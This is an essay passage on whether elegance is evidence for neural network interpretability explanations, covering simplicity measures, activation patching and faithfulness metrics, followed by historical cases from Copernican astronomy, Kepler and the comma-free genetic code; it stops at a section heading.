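# Should elegance guide which interpretability explanations researchers believe?

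## What elegance means, and what counts as explaining a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, distinguishes it from behavioural evaluation, which examines what outputs a model produces, and from input attribution, which identifies the parts of the input an output depends on. The work is necessary because nobody writes the algorithm that a network follows. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good enough. Researchers can inspect the exact value of every number and still not know how the network does its task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this a paradox in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

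Researchers trying to explain a neural network sometimes end up with two accounts of it. One names, in a single sentence, an algorithm that a mathematician would recognise. The other is what interpretability researchers call a bag of heuristics, a long list of partial rules that each apply to some inputs and shift the answer one way or another, with no single algorithm behind them. Many people would want to believe the first account even if the second predicted more of what the network does. Eminent scientists have also favoured simplicity. Alan Baker's *Simplicity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Newton's remark that nature "is pleased with simplicity", and Lavoisier's view that if chemistry could do without phlogiston, then phlogiston almost certainly did not exist. Whether such a preference is any guide to what a network computes depends partly on what exactly people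 prefer.

### Kinds of elegance

Elegance is a cluster of aesthetic merits, chiefly simplicity, symmetry and unity. Philosophers often use the word more narrowly. Baker uses it only for the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, and uses "parsimony" for the number of kinds of thing that exist according to the theory. Improving one typically worsens the other. For example, astronomers postulated Neptune to explain irregularities in the orbits of other planets, which added an object but avoided complicating the laws of celestial mechanics.

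Measuring parsimony requires deciding what to count. Baker's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity*, is a damaged lawn. Explaining the damage by twelve rabbits involves more animals than explaining it by one deer and three rabbits, but fewer kinds of animal. In a neural network, the entities might be single neurons, groups of neurons or steps of an algorithm, and logic alone does not determine which to count.

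Description length avoids some of this by measuring an explanation in bits, the number of binary digits needed to state it. Its theoretical limit is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data and then stops. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares two sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line program prints it. The other comes from tossing a coin, and the shortest program for it is almost certainly about as long as the sequence. No program can find the shortest program for every set of data, and for small data sets the answer may depend on the programming language. In practice, people choose a more limited code and minimise L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data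 D once H is known.

The second term matters a good deal for the choice between the sentence and the list, because it counts the bits needed to correct each explanation's mistakes. Suppose a network answers yes or no on 10,000 inputs, and the sentence predicts 90% of the answers and the list 99%. If the errors follow no pattern, correcting the sentence takes about 4,690 bits and correcting the list about 808. The list therefore gives the shorter total description as long as writing it out takes no more than about 3,880 bits more than writing out the sentence, or roughly 485 characters of ordinary text. With only 1,000 inputs, that limit falls to a tenth. So a measure of simplicity can favour the messier account, and will tend to do so more as the number of observations grows.

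Measures of simplicity can also rank the same pair of explanations differently. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) give a toy case in *Interpretability as Compression*, restated here in terms of text. Half of a network's inputs are in French, half are about law, and the two properties are independent. One explanation says that the network represents two features, "French" and "law", and switches on both for a French legal text. A rival says that it represents three features, of which at most one is ever on: "French but not law", "law but not French" and "French law". Both reproduce the network's internal state equally well. The rival is simpler by the number of features in use on an average input (0.75 against 1), but the original is simpler by the number of bits, counted feature by feature (2 against about 2.43). If every French text were a legal text and the reverse, the rival would be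 simpler in bits too, so which explanation is simpler depends on the data as well as the measure. The framework of explanatory virtues that Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose for the field in *Evaluating Explanations* accordingly lists parsimony, description length and Kolmogorov complexity as separate virtues.

They also define unification, the capacity of an explanation to connect observations that would otherwise look unrelated. In their notation it is the average, over the data that might turn up, of

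log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ],

which is large when explanation E makes the observations x₁ to xₙ much more probable together than one would expect from taking them singly. Symmetry is something else again: some change to the problem leaves the account as it was, as when an algorithm for addition treats a + b and b + a alike. And people often call an explanation beautiful because it surprised them. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention a small network trained on a kind of addition that a person might do by carrying digits. It had learned a method built on waves, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Surprise of this sort depends on what the audience expected, so it is hard to see how it could be evidence about the network.

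### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers, divided into stages called layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input.

Most language models are transformers, a design that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes part by part. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one, a list of numbers representing it. In GPT-2, an early language model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, the list has 768 numbers. Each later layer adds to the numbers in the list at each position. An attention head brings in information from earlier positions,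 so the list at "Peace" can reflect the "Nobel" before it. The MLP, or feed-forward layer, processes each position separately and contains what researchers usually call a transformer's neurons. The tiny network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) has 512 of them. Finally, the model turns the list at the last position into logits, one score for each possible next token (50,257 in GPT-2), and converts the scores into probabilities. After "The Colosseum is in", the logit for "Rome" should be high.

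Reverse-engineering a network means working back from these numbers to the algorithm they implement. Sharkey and colleagues break the job into three steps: divide the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test the hypotheses. The first step is already difficult because many single neurons, the obvious candidates for parts, respond to several unrelated things, and attention heads have the same problem. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

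Prediction alone would be a poor standard, though, because one can always predict a network's output perfectly by writing out every multiplication and addition it performs on an input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation, and they reject it as a good one because it compresses nothing. Some simplicity is therefore part of what people mean by explaining a network, so a critic of elegance has to object to something narrower than simplicity in general.

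Researchers also disagree about whether a network has one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation is right or wrong depending on whether it matches the network's own internal steps. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that complex systems divide up in a single natural way, and would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On their view, a researcher might reasonably choose the neater of two divisions that do equally well, but neither view gives a reason to excuse poor predictions because an explanation is neat.

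### How researchers test an explanation

Ablation means removing or neutralising a component and observing what the network then fails to do. The crudest way is to set the component's activations to zero. Because zero has no special meaning inside a network, many researchers use the component's average activation over a set of inputs instead.

Activation patching is more selective than zeroing a component, since it replaces the component's activations with ones from another run of the network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so a large shift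 suggests that the component processes which landmark is named. Zeroing the same component could have changed the answer for many other reasons.

Copying activations from an altered prompt into a normal run shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, while copying normal activations into the altered run shows which are sufficient to restore it. If either of two components can do the job alone, disrupting one changes nothing because the other takes over, so neither seems to matter when tested for necessity. Something like this happens in real transformers. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components compensated for about 0.7 of the lost effect. An explanation can therefore be too short because the test missed the backup components.

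Components that survive such tests make up a circuit, a subset of the network that supposedly carries out a particular task. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit, or any other explanation, matches what the network does. A common version, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses, ablates everything outside the circuit and computes

(circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (whole network's score − score with everything ablated).

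If the whole network scores 10 on some measure, the fully ablated network scores 2 and the circuit scores 8, then faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.75. This score depends only on outputs, so a circuit could have a faithfulness of 1 and still reach its answers by different steps from the network's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness, which is a match between the intermediate steps.

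The faithfulness score can be unreliable even as a measure of behaviour. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that it varies with what is ablated, at which token positions and with what replacement values. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits that four automatic search methods had found in language models. The circuits in each pair were the same size, so neither had the advantage of being larger. They scored each circuit by how close its output probabilities came to the whole network's, then checked on fresh prompts how often it gave the network's answer. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the better score agreed with the network less often. Their check also replaces activations outside the circuit, so it does not show the undisturbed mechanism either. Still,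 a high faithfulness score is weaker support for a tidy circuit than it appears to be.

Coverage is the share of a system's behaviour, over inputs and tasks, that an explanation predicts correctly. It can be low even when faithfulness is high. Patching experiments use a particular set of prompts and, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn, support no conclusions about behaviour outside that set. A circuit that accounts almost perfectly for a model's behaviour on sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" may explain very little of what the model does on other inputs.

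Fraction of variance explained applies when an explanation is a formula for some quantity, such as a neuron's activation. It is one minus the ratio of the variance of the formula's errors to the variance of the quantity. If a neuron's activation has a variance of 4 across inputs and the errors have a variance of 1, the formula explains 75% of the variance. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a figure of 93% for one method of rewriting GPT-2's internal state, but this doesn't show whether the other 7% is noise or something the network's answers depend on.

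### Testing, believing and teaching

Someone who prefers the elegant explanation of a network may be doing any of three things with it, and the case for elegance is much stronger for some of these things than for others.

Researchers who favour an elegant explanation may be deciding what to test next. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished pursuing a theory, which means thinking it worth further work, from accepting it, which means treating it as true. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) analyses pursuit as a weighing of expected benefits against costs, and argues that simplicity or unifying power can be a good reason to investigate an idea even when it is not enough reason to accept it. This seems right for interpretability. A one-sentence algorithm usually implies definite results for ablation and patching, so a researcher can start with it without believing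 it, and find out with fairly little work if it is wrong.

Or they may be deciding what to teach. *Theoretical virtues, truth and the epistemic aim of scientific theorizing* notes that a virtue may count as epistemic because it promotes understanding, which depends on what human minds can take in. A lecturer can present the one-sentence account without misleading anyone if she adds that it fails on a tenth of inputs.

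The dispute is mainly about belief. Richard Swinburne, whom Baker quotes, holds that simplicity is evidence for truth as a basic principle of reason. Others want an argument for this principle, or suspect that scientists merely learn to admire whatever features successful theories have had, a thesis known as aesthetic induction. Baker comments that a link between simplicity and aesthetic value is better suited to defending a rule about which theories to work with than a rule about which to believe.

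Swinburne's principle, like most modern versions of Occam's razor, applies only when other things are equal. They are not equal here, because the list predicts more than the sentence does. Anyone who still believes the sentence needs its simplicity to outweigh a known loss of accuracy, and has to say how large a loss simplicity can outweigh. Sober (1998) calls this the weighting problem in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, and separates it from the questions of what makes a hypothesis simple and why simplicity should affect belief at all.

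## Planetary astronomy from Ptolemy to Kepler

Nicolaus Copernicus, who in 1543 put the Sun rather than the Earth at the centre of the planets' motions, is the usual example of a scientist who let elegance outweigh accuracy. He is a questionable precedent for believing the neater of two explanations of a neural network when it is somewhat less accurate. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* quotes the economist Gregory Mankiw, who told his colleagues in 1990 that the Copernican system was more elegant than the older one but for many years predicted less well. It is doubtful that the Copernican system did predict less well, and Mankiw's version also treats several elegant features of the new astronomy as one, though only some of them turned out to be true.

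### Ptolemy's circles

Claudius Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century, wanted to predict where each planet would appear against the stars. Planets usually drift eastward, but from time to time each one slows and moves backwards for some weeks, called retrograde motion, before resuming its course. In Ptolemy's *Almagest*, the planet travels round a small circle, the epicycle, while the epicycle's centre travels round a larger circle, the deferent. When the planet is on the part of the epicycle nearest the Earth, it moves in the opposite direction to the epicycle's centre, so it appears to go backwards.

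If the true orbits were perfect circles, two steady circular motions would predict the planets' positions exactly, as Rushkin (2015), in *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion*, explains. In fact the orbits are slightly elliptical, and a planet speeds up as it nears the Sun. Ptolemy therefore moved the deferent's centre, C, a little way from the Earth, T. He also added a point E, the equant, on the far side of C and at the same distance from it. The epicycle's centre, P, moves along its circle at whatever speed makes the line from E to P turn at a constant rate Ω. If the deferent has radius R, the direction of P at time t is

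α = Ωt − arcsin[(CE/R) sin Ωt] as seen from C, and

θ = arctan[sin α / (cos α + TC/R)] as seen from the Earth.

An astronomer then adds the planet's own position on the epicycle.

The equant made the model much more accurate. According to *From heliocentrism to epicycles* (2022), a model with an off-centre deferent but no equant misplaces Mars by up to about 10°, or twenty times the width of the full Moon. Rushkin's analysis shows why the equant works. Let e be the eccentricity of the true orbit, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle. Ptolemy's model gets the planet's changing speed right to first order in e as long as TC and CE add up to 2eR. It would have been right to second order as well if he had divided that distance in the ratio 5 to 3 instead of equally.

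### What Copernicus disliked, and what he joined together

Copernicus thought the equant broke an ancient rule that heavenly bodies move uniformly in circles, because the point P stays on a circle but its motion looks uniform only from an empty spot away from the centre. McAllister (1996), in *Beauty and Revolution in Science*, quotes an early sketch in which Copernicus calls such theories "neither perfect enough nor sufficiently in accordance with reason". He replaced the equant with small extra circles that turned uniformly. *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* reports that, for Mars, the two devices agree in longitude (position along the Sun's yearly path) to about 4 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 18* (2025) reports that the observations available to Copernicus were good to about 10 arcminutes, so nobody could have told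 the devices apart by watching Mars. He made the change on principle, and the evidence neither required it nor ruled it out.

He also complained that Ptolemy's system did not connect the planets to one another. His preface compares the older astronomy to a hand, a foot and a head from different bodies, which together would make a monster. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, interprets this as a point about the sizes of the planets' circles. Ptolemy's predictions depend only on the ratio of each planet's epicycle to its deferent, so doubling both circles for Mars and leaving Jupiter's unchanged would not alter the predicted positions.

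The models also shared an odd pattern, which Rushkin sets out. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the planet takes a year to go round its epicycle, and its direction from the epicycle's centre matches the Sun's direction from the Earth. For Mercury and Venus, the epicycle's centre takes a year to go round the deferent and stays in line with the Sun. So in each of the five models, the motion on one circle matches the Sun's in both rate and direction. Ptolemy's theory doesn't explain any of these ten agreements.

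Copernicus explained the year-long circle as the Earth's orbit, which appears in every planet's motion because we observe the planets from a moving Earth. Retrograde motion then needs no separate mechanism. Mars seems to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it, as a slower car does from the window of a faster one.

The sizes of the orbits follow too, because the Earth's orbit now appears in every planet's model and can serve as a common unit. Mars's epicycle is about two-thirds the size of its deferent, so its orbit must be about one and a half times the size of the Earth's. Most of the numbers needed for this conversion had been in the *Almagest* for fourteen centuries. Using Ptolemy's figures and taking the Earth's distance from the Sun as 1, Rushkin obtains distances of 0.375 for Mercury (the modern value is 0.387), 0.719 for Venus (0.723), 1.519 for Mars (1.524), 5.217 for Jupiter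 (5.204) and 9.231 for Saturn (9.582). In this arrangement, planets farther from the Sun also take longer to go round it, from 88 days for Mercury to more than 29 years for Saturn.

Copernicus's system was no simpler than Ptolemy's in its parts. It still used circles and small epicycles, and Gingerich counts 18 circles for the longitudes of the Sun, Moon and planets, compared with Ptolemy's 15. In his early sketch, quoted in McAllister's *Truth and Beauty in Scientific Reason* (1989), Copernicus hoped for "fewer and much simpler constructions". In his 1543 book, he claimed greater harmony instead.

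People now speak of "adding epicycles" when someone keeps patching a failing theory with ad hoc repairs. The phrase comes from a story that medieval astronomers kept adding circles to Ptolemy's system. As late as 1969, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* gave each planet 40 to 60 epicycles by the thirteenth century. Gingerich tested the story by recomputing the Alfonsine Tables, the thirteenth-century tables from which later astronomers worked. He found that they used one epicycle for each outer planet and almost all of Ptolemy's original numbers. Positions he calculated from them closely matched those in the most successful almanac of the early sixteenth century. Griffiths, in *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution?*, objects that a theory can become complicated without gaining circles, and that Copernicus also had in mind a rival school, one of whose models used 79 spheres. This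 is a fair point about what Copernicus may have been reacting to, but it doesn't show that his system was simpler than Ptolemy's.

### How well each system predicted

Gingerich compared sixteenth-century almanacs with modern calculations of the planets' actual positions. Errors for Mars reached about 5° in both Ptolemaic and Copernican almanacs. In August 1593 Tycho Brahe, the Danish astronomer whose naked-eye observations were the best of the age, found that the Copernican tables put Mars 4° 7½′ too far west and the Ptolemaic tables put it 5° 18½′ too far east (Gingerich 2011, *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it*).

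Two systems can have the same worst error and still differ in accuracy on ordinary nights. *Inference* used Tycho's notebooks from 1564 to 1601 to count how often each system came closer when he checked both against a longitude he had observed.

| Body | Comparisons | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 59 | 7 | 51 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 43 | 7 | 35 | 1 |
| Saturn | 46 | 16 | 30 | 0 |
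| Mercury | 32 | 11 | 20 | 1 |
| Venus | 30 | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Sun | 73 | 54 | 15 | 4 |
| All | 301 | 122 | 172 | 7 |

Ptolemy did better in latitude (the distance north or south of the Sun's path) for the three outer planets, in 84 of 132 comparisons. *Inference* concludes that astronomers had a good, purely observational reason to adopt the Copernican theory.

That seems too strong. Tycho made 31 of the 59 comparisons for Mars in just two years, many of them within days of each other, so the count includes the same error many times. The comparison is also between tables, which depend on the numbers put into a theory as well as on its geometry. The Alfonsine Tables used Ptolemy's ancient values, while the Copernican tables dated from 1551. In August 1593 the two disagreed by more than 9°. Since the two geometries differ for Mars by only a few arcminutes, most of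 that gap probably came from the numbers.

Tycho's eclipse records support the same conclusion. For the lunar eclipse of September 1578, the Copernican predictions were 5 to 10 minutes late and the Ptolemaic predictions were 45 to 70 minutes late. The Moon orbits the Earth in both systems, so the better timing cannot be evidence that the Earth moves.

In 1543, an astronomer who cared only about accuracy had no reason to switch from Ptolemy's system to Copernicus's. Tycho's first check, in 1564, covered four planets, and each system was more accurate for two of them. By the 1590s, such an astronomer had good reason to use the Copernican tables for Mars and Jupiter and the Ptolemaic ones for the Sun and Venus. But he could also have kept the Earth still and updated Ptolemy's numbers. There was also evidence against a moving Earth, since its motion should have made some stars appear to shift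 against others over the year, and nobody had seen such a shift.

This weakens the case as a precedent. Because the two systems predicted about equally well, Copernicus's supporters were not knowingly giving up accuracy for elegance. Other things were nearly equal, as Swinburne's principle requires, so the episode offers little evidence about whether to believe a neat explanation that predicts less than its rival.

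### Kepler's solids and Kepler's ellipse

Once astronomers could put the planets' distances on a common scale, they could ask what determined those distances. Johannes Kepler proposed an answer in his *Mysterium Cosmographicum* of 1596. There are exactly five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron, and the six planets then known had five gaps between them. Kepler imagined a sphere for each planet and fitted one solid into each gap, so that its corners touched the outer sphere and its faces touched the inner one. The scheme gave a single explanation for both the number of planets and their spacing.

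Kepler's scheme of nesting the five regular solids between the planets' spheres doesn't fit the planets' spacing very well. The tetrahedron, which he placed between Jupiter and Mars, requires the outer sphere to be 3 times as wide as the inner one. The dodecahedron, which he placed between Mars and the Earth, requires 1.26 times. Kepler gave the spheres some thickness to allow for each planet's varying distance from the Sun, so the ratio to compare is the outer planet's nearest distance to the inner planet's farthest. On modern figures these ratios are 2.97 and 1.36. The first is nearly perfect, but the second is out by about 7%. The five solids can also be arranged in 120 orders, which give 30 different sets of spacings, so a rough match with one of them is not very surprising. Kepler never gave up the idea, and published a second edition of his book on it in 1621. The discovery of Uranus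 in 1781 left a gap with no solid to fill it.

Kepler's work on Mars went differently. Around 1600 he became Tycho's assistant and gained access to his observations. Copernicus had let the other planets vary in speed but not the Earth, a leftover from the uniform motion on Ptolemy's epicycles. Kepler thought that the Sun drove the planets round, so the Earth too should move faster when nearer the Sun. If so, the Earth's orbit had to be only half as far off-centre as Copernicus had supposed.

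Kepler tested this by triangulation. Mars returns to the same point of its orbit every 687 days, when the Earth is 43 days short of two circuits. Sightings 687 days apart therefore show Mars in one place from two positions of the Earth, and a series of such sightings traces the Earth's orbit. The result confirmed his hypothesis. According to Gingerich, this correction, which still used a circle, reduced the largest errors for Mars from nearly 5° to about half a degree.

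A discrepancy of up to 8 arcminutes remained in the direction of Mars as seen from the Sun, about a quarter of the full Moon's width. Kepler could have ignored it if his observations had been good only to 10 arcminutes. But Kuhn estimates in *Assimilation of Copernican Astronomy* that Tycho's planetary positions were normally reliable to about 4 arcminutes, and Gingerich puts the typical error at 2 or less. Kepler decided that he could not blame the observations. He tried various ovals and settled on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which he published in 1609. After he had put the Earth on an ellipse as well, the largest errors in Mars's position in the sky fell from about 30 arcminutes to 2.

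The discrepancy of 8 arcminutes ruled out Kepler's circle but did not single out the ellipse. Several other ovals fitted equally well, and the astronomer David Fabricius told Kepler that he could match the observations with a set of circles. He was probably right, since *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (1985) finds that circular models with one or two extra epicycles could have met the standard of Tycho's data. In 1607 Fabricius called the loss of circular motion absurd and asked Kepler to save the circle with "another little epicycle". The modern criticism about adding epicycles fits Fabricius better than anyone else in this history, because he wanted one to protect a principle he found beautiful. Kepler replied that Fabricius's model was beautiful but was a child of geometry, and that he preferred the children of physics. The Sun's place at the focus suggested to him a physical cause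 for the orbit, although the physics he proposed was wrong.

Other astronomers disliked the ellipse too. Peter Crüger, a mathematician in Danzig, rejected Kepler's theory in 1624. Five years later, after working with Kepler's 1627 planetary tables, he wrote that the elliptical orbits no longer repelled him. McAllister, who treats scientific revolutions as breaks with an established taste, reads this as a case of accuracy overcoming taste. Galileo still did not accept the ellipse, and his *Dialogue* of 1632 presents only systems built from circles.

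### Which parts survived

Many early admirers of Copernicus's system praised its uniform circular motion, the part that later failed. Erasmus Reinhold, who computed the Copernican tables, wrote on the title page of his copy of Copernicus's book that celestial motion is uniform and circular. Tycho wrote in 1587 that the equant was a far greater absurdity than a moving Earth. Yet planets do change speed, roughly as the equant requires, so Copernicus had rejected as ugly a device that reflected a real feature of their motion. Kepler's ellipse replaced Copernicus's uniform circles and small epicycles, but astronomers kept the Earth's place among the planets and the common scale of distances.

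One explanation is that these parts unified the evidence, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, and that their beauty was irrelevant. If the year-long circle in each planet's model is the Earth's orbit, all ten agreements with the Sun have to hold, whereas any of them could have failed if the Earth stands still and each planet has its own mechanism. An astronomer can count these agreements without judging whether the model is beautiful. Tycho thought the Earth was too sluggish to move, but his own system also accounts for all ten, because in it the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun.

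The common scale also led to new claims that could prove false. Ptolemy's followers held that Mars was always farther away than the Sun, but on the Copernican scale Mars at its closest is only about half as far away as the Sun. Tycho tried to measure this several times in the 1580s, and in 1587 he announced that Mars did come that close. He later found that his correction for the bending of light in the atmosphere had produced the result. The planets were about twenty times farther away than anyone thought, so naked-eye measurements could not have settled the matter. In 1619 Kepler published a law that he could not have stated without a common scale: the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun.

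Gingerich would not separate unification from beauty in this way. He calls the interlocking of the orbits a profound simplification and also "a grand aesthetic view of the structure of the Universe", and unity is part of elegance. This is a convincing account of what moved Copernicus. But the same taste made him reject the equant, so it can't explain why the interlocking orbits lasted when his rejection of the equant did not.

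The solids are a harder case for the unification reading, because they also connected facts that had seemed unrelated. But Kepler could choose among 30 sets of spacings and still missed the spacing between Mars and the Earth by 7%, whereas the agreements with the Sun follow from the Earth's motion with nothing to adjust.

Unification did not settle whether the Earth moves. According to course notes from Tufts University, the bodies have the same relative positions in Tycho's system as in Copernicus's, apart from small differences in the orbits, so the ten agreements support both systems equally. Crupi quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon's view that Tycho's was clearly the best theory available until Newton's dynamics, which came more than a century after Copernicus's book.

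## The comma-free genetic code

Kepler used the five regular solids to explain why there were six planets. In 1956 Francis Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel used an equally neat argument to explain why living things build their proteins from twenty kinds of amino acid. They derived the number twenty from the assumption that cells read genes without punctuation. An experiment refuted the theory about five years later. The code that cells actually use looks untidy by comparison, but it has an order that the theorists of the 1950s had not been looking for.

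### Four bases and twenty amino acids

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred, and their order determines how the chain folds and what it does. DNA is also a chain, made of four kinds of base, A, C, G and T. Cells copy a gene into RNA, a similar molecule with the base U in place of T, and build the protein from the copy. After Crick and James Watson worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, biologists wanted to know how a sequence of four kinds of base could specify a sequence of twenty kinds of amino acid.

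Nobody could yet sequence DNA, so researchers began with arithmetic. Single bases could specify only 4 amino acids, and pairs only 16. Triplets could specify 64, more than three times the 20 needed.

The physicist George Gamow made the first attempt. Roth's *Deciphering the Genetic Code* describes how he imagined amino acids fitting into diamond-shaped gaps in DNA, with a base at each corner of the gap. There are 64 possible diamonds, but they fall into exactly 20 kinds if swapping opposite corners makes no difference. Gamow had a list of 25 common amino acids and kept only the first 20 because his scheme had no room for more. Watson and Crick distrusted his list and wrote their own, which also had 20 amino acids and turned out, partly by luck, to be right.

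Gamow's code soon failed. Neighbouring diamonds shared bases, so the code ruled out some pairs of adjacent amino acids, and the biologist Sydney Brenner showed that known proteins broke these rules. The number 20 still influenced researchers. Brenner later told Goldstein (2018), in *On Francis Crick, the genetic code, and a clever kid*, that 20 "became the magic number", and that people assumed there must be something in any scheme that produced it.

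### Why the code needs no commas

A row of triplets with no gaps between them can be read in three ways, depending on where the reader starts. In *Comma-less Codes*, a note for a small club of coding enthusiasts founded by Gamow, Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) considered two ways a cell might avoid mistakes. The cell might always start at one end and read in order. Or perhaps only certain triplets stand for amino acids, and starting in the wrong place produces only triplets that don't. They had no evidence for or against the first idea, and they developed the second.

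They asked how many triplets could make sense under this rule if amino acids may follow one another in any order. AAA cannot, because two in a row give AAAAAA, which also contains AAA in the wrong positions. The same goes for CCC, GGG and UUU, which leaves 60 triplets. These fall into 20 groups of three, such as AGU, GUA and UAG, in which moving the first base of one triplet to the end gives the next. If AGU makes sense, GUA and UAG cannot, because two AGUs in a row give AGUAGU, which contains both in the wrong positions. At most one triplet in each group can therefore stand for an amino acid, so the maximum is (64 − 4)/3 = 20.

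Codes that reach this maximum do exist. In one of those in the note, restated here with the bases in alphabetical order, a triplet makes sense if its middle base comes later in the alphabet than its first base and no earlier than its third. AGC, CUG and ACA all qualify. Written together they make

AGCCUGACA.

A reader who starts one base late finds GCC and UGA, and one who starts two bases late finds CCU and GAC. None of these four makes sense, because in each the middle base is no later than the first. Starting one or two bases late gives only nonsense in any sequence of allowed triplets. If the reader starts one base late, an allowed triplet's middle and third bases become the first and middle bases of the misread triplet. The misread triplet's middle base is then never later than its first, as it would have to be in an allowed triplet. If the reader starts two bases late, the next triplet's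 first and middle bases become the misread triplet's middle and third. Its third base is then always later than its middle, which is never true of an allowed triplet. The cell can therefore read the gene correctly without commas or a signal marking where the gene begins.

The comma-free argument is better than Kepler's argument from the solids, because it has nothing to adjust and gives exactly the right number. But twenty is easy to reach from four bases. Gamow's diamonds had already produced it, and so did a scheme that considered only which bases a triplet contained, not their order (4 triplets of a single base, 12 with two different bases and 4 with three). At most one of these schemes could be right, so agreement with the number was weak evidence for any of them.

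In the lasting parts of Copernicus's astronomy, one assumption explained many observations. The Earth's motion, for example, accounted for ten separate agreements with the Sun. The comma-free code accounted for only one observation, that there are twenty amino acids. It seems to explain more because it also answers how a cell finds the start of each triplet, but nobody had observed that cells manage without a marked starting point. That was the theory's own assumption.

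### How far people trusted it

The code's inventors were cautious about it. They began their note with Francis Bacon's remark that nature is many times subtler than argument, and ended it by saying that the idea might have some biological importance but "in any case it makes a nice problem". When they published the idea in 1957, they called their assumptions "too precarious for us to feel much confidence in it" (quoted in Roth). Soon afterwards, Crick wrote that he could not tell whether the idea was complete nonsense or the heart of the matter.

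Others were less cautious. According to Roth, the code quickly won scientists over through its elegance alone, and for several years all thinking started from it. This is probably an exaggeration, because Crick and Brenner were also working on the alternative. In Web of Stories' *Sense and nonsense*, an interview recorded in 1994, Brenner calls the comma-free code "a very brilliant theory". He also recalls a rival theory that he named after Humpty Dumpty, in which the cell starts at the beginning and reads in threes until the end. He saw that mutations could help distinguish the two. If 44 of the 64 triplets were nonsense, as the comma-free code required, a large share of mutations should destroy a gene's message.

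Nautilus' *The Thrill of Defeat* (2015) describes the experiments that followed. Brenner and Crick treated viruses with a dye that they thought added or removed single bases. One change usually disabled a protein, but a change of the opposite kind in the same stretch of the gene often restored it. This would be expected if the cell reads bases in threes from a fixed point, because the second change puts the later bases back into their original triplets. In a comma-free code, an extra base should do only local damage, because the triplets after it can still be read in only one way.

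However, the magic number twenty also had a drawback. Goldstein points out that as early as 1955 Crick had imagined redundant codes, in which several triplets stand for the same amino acid. Crick still preferred schemes with exactly twenty words.

### A chain of one repeated base

Two biochemists outside this circle, Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei at the US National Institutes of Health, refuted the comma-free code. In *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli* (1961), they report that they broke open bacteria and prepared an extract that could still make protein. They added radioactive amino acids and a chosen RNA, separated out the protein, and measured its radioactivity to see how much of each amino acid it had taken up.

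One of the RNAs was an artificial chain containing only U. Radioactive phenylalanine gave 44 counts per minute per milligram of protein with no added RNA, and 39,800 with the chain of U's. Chains of A or C barely changed the count, and the chain of U's had little effect on 17 other amino acids. The product's solubility also matched that of a pure chain of phenylalanine. According to a note added before printing, a chain of C's caused proline to be incorporated.

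In a comma-free code, UUU and CCC cannot stand for anything. Nirenberg and Matthaei's result counted against such a code even though they had not yet established how many bases specify an amino acid, because a repeated word of two or more U's reads the same from every starting point. A defender could still have argued that the extract misread a nonsense triplet because the chain was artificial and in a test tube, but later findings soon made this defence untenable. Crick and Brenner found that adding one or two bases to a gene disabled its protein but adding three could restore it, which showed that the cell reads bases in threes. In *The Croonian Lecture, 1966*, Crick reported that experiments with RNA of mixed bases had made it likely that most triplets stand for some amino acid, which a comma-free code does not allow.

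Nirenberg first presented the result to a mostly empty room at a congress in Moscow in August 1961. When Crick heard of it, he had Nirenberg give the talk again to more than a thousand people.

### The order in the real code

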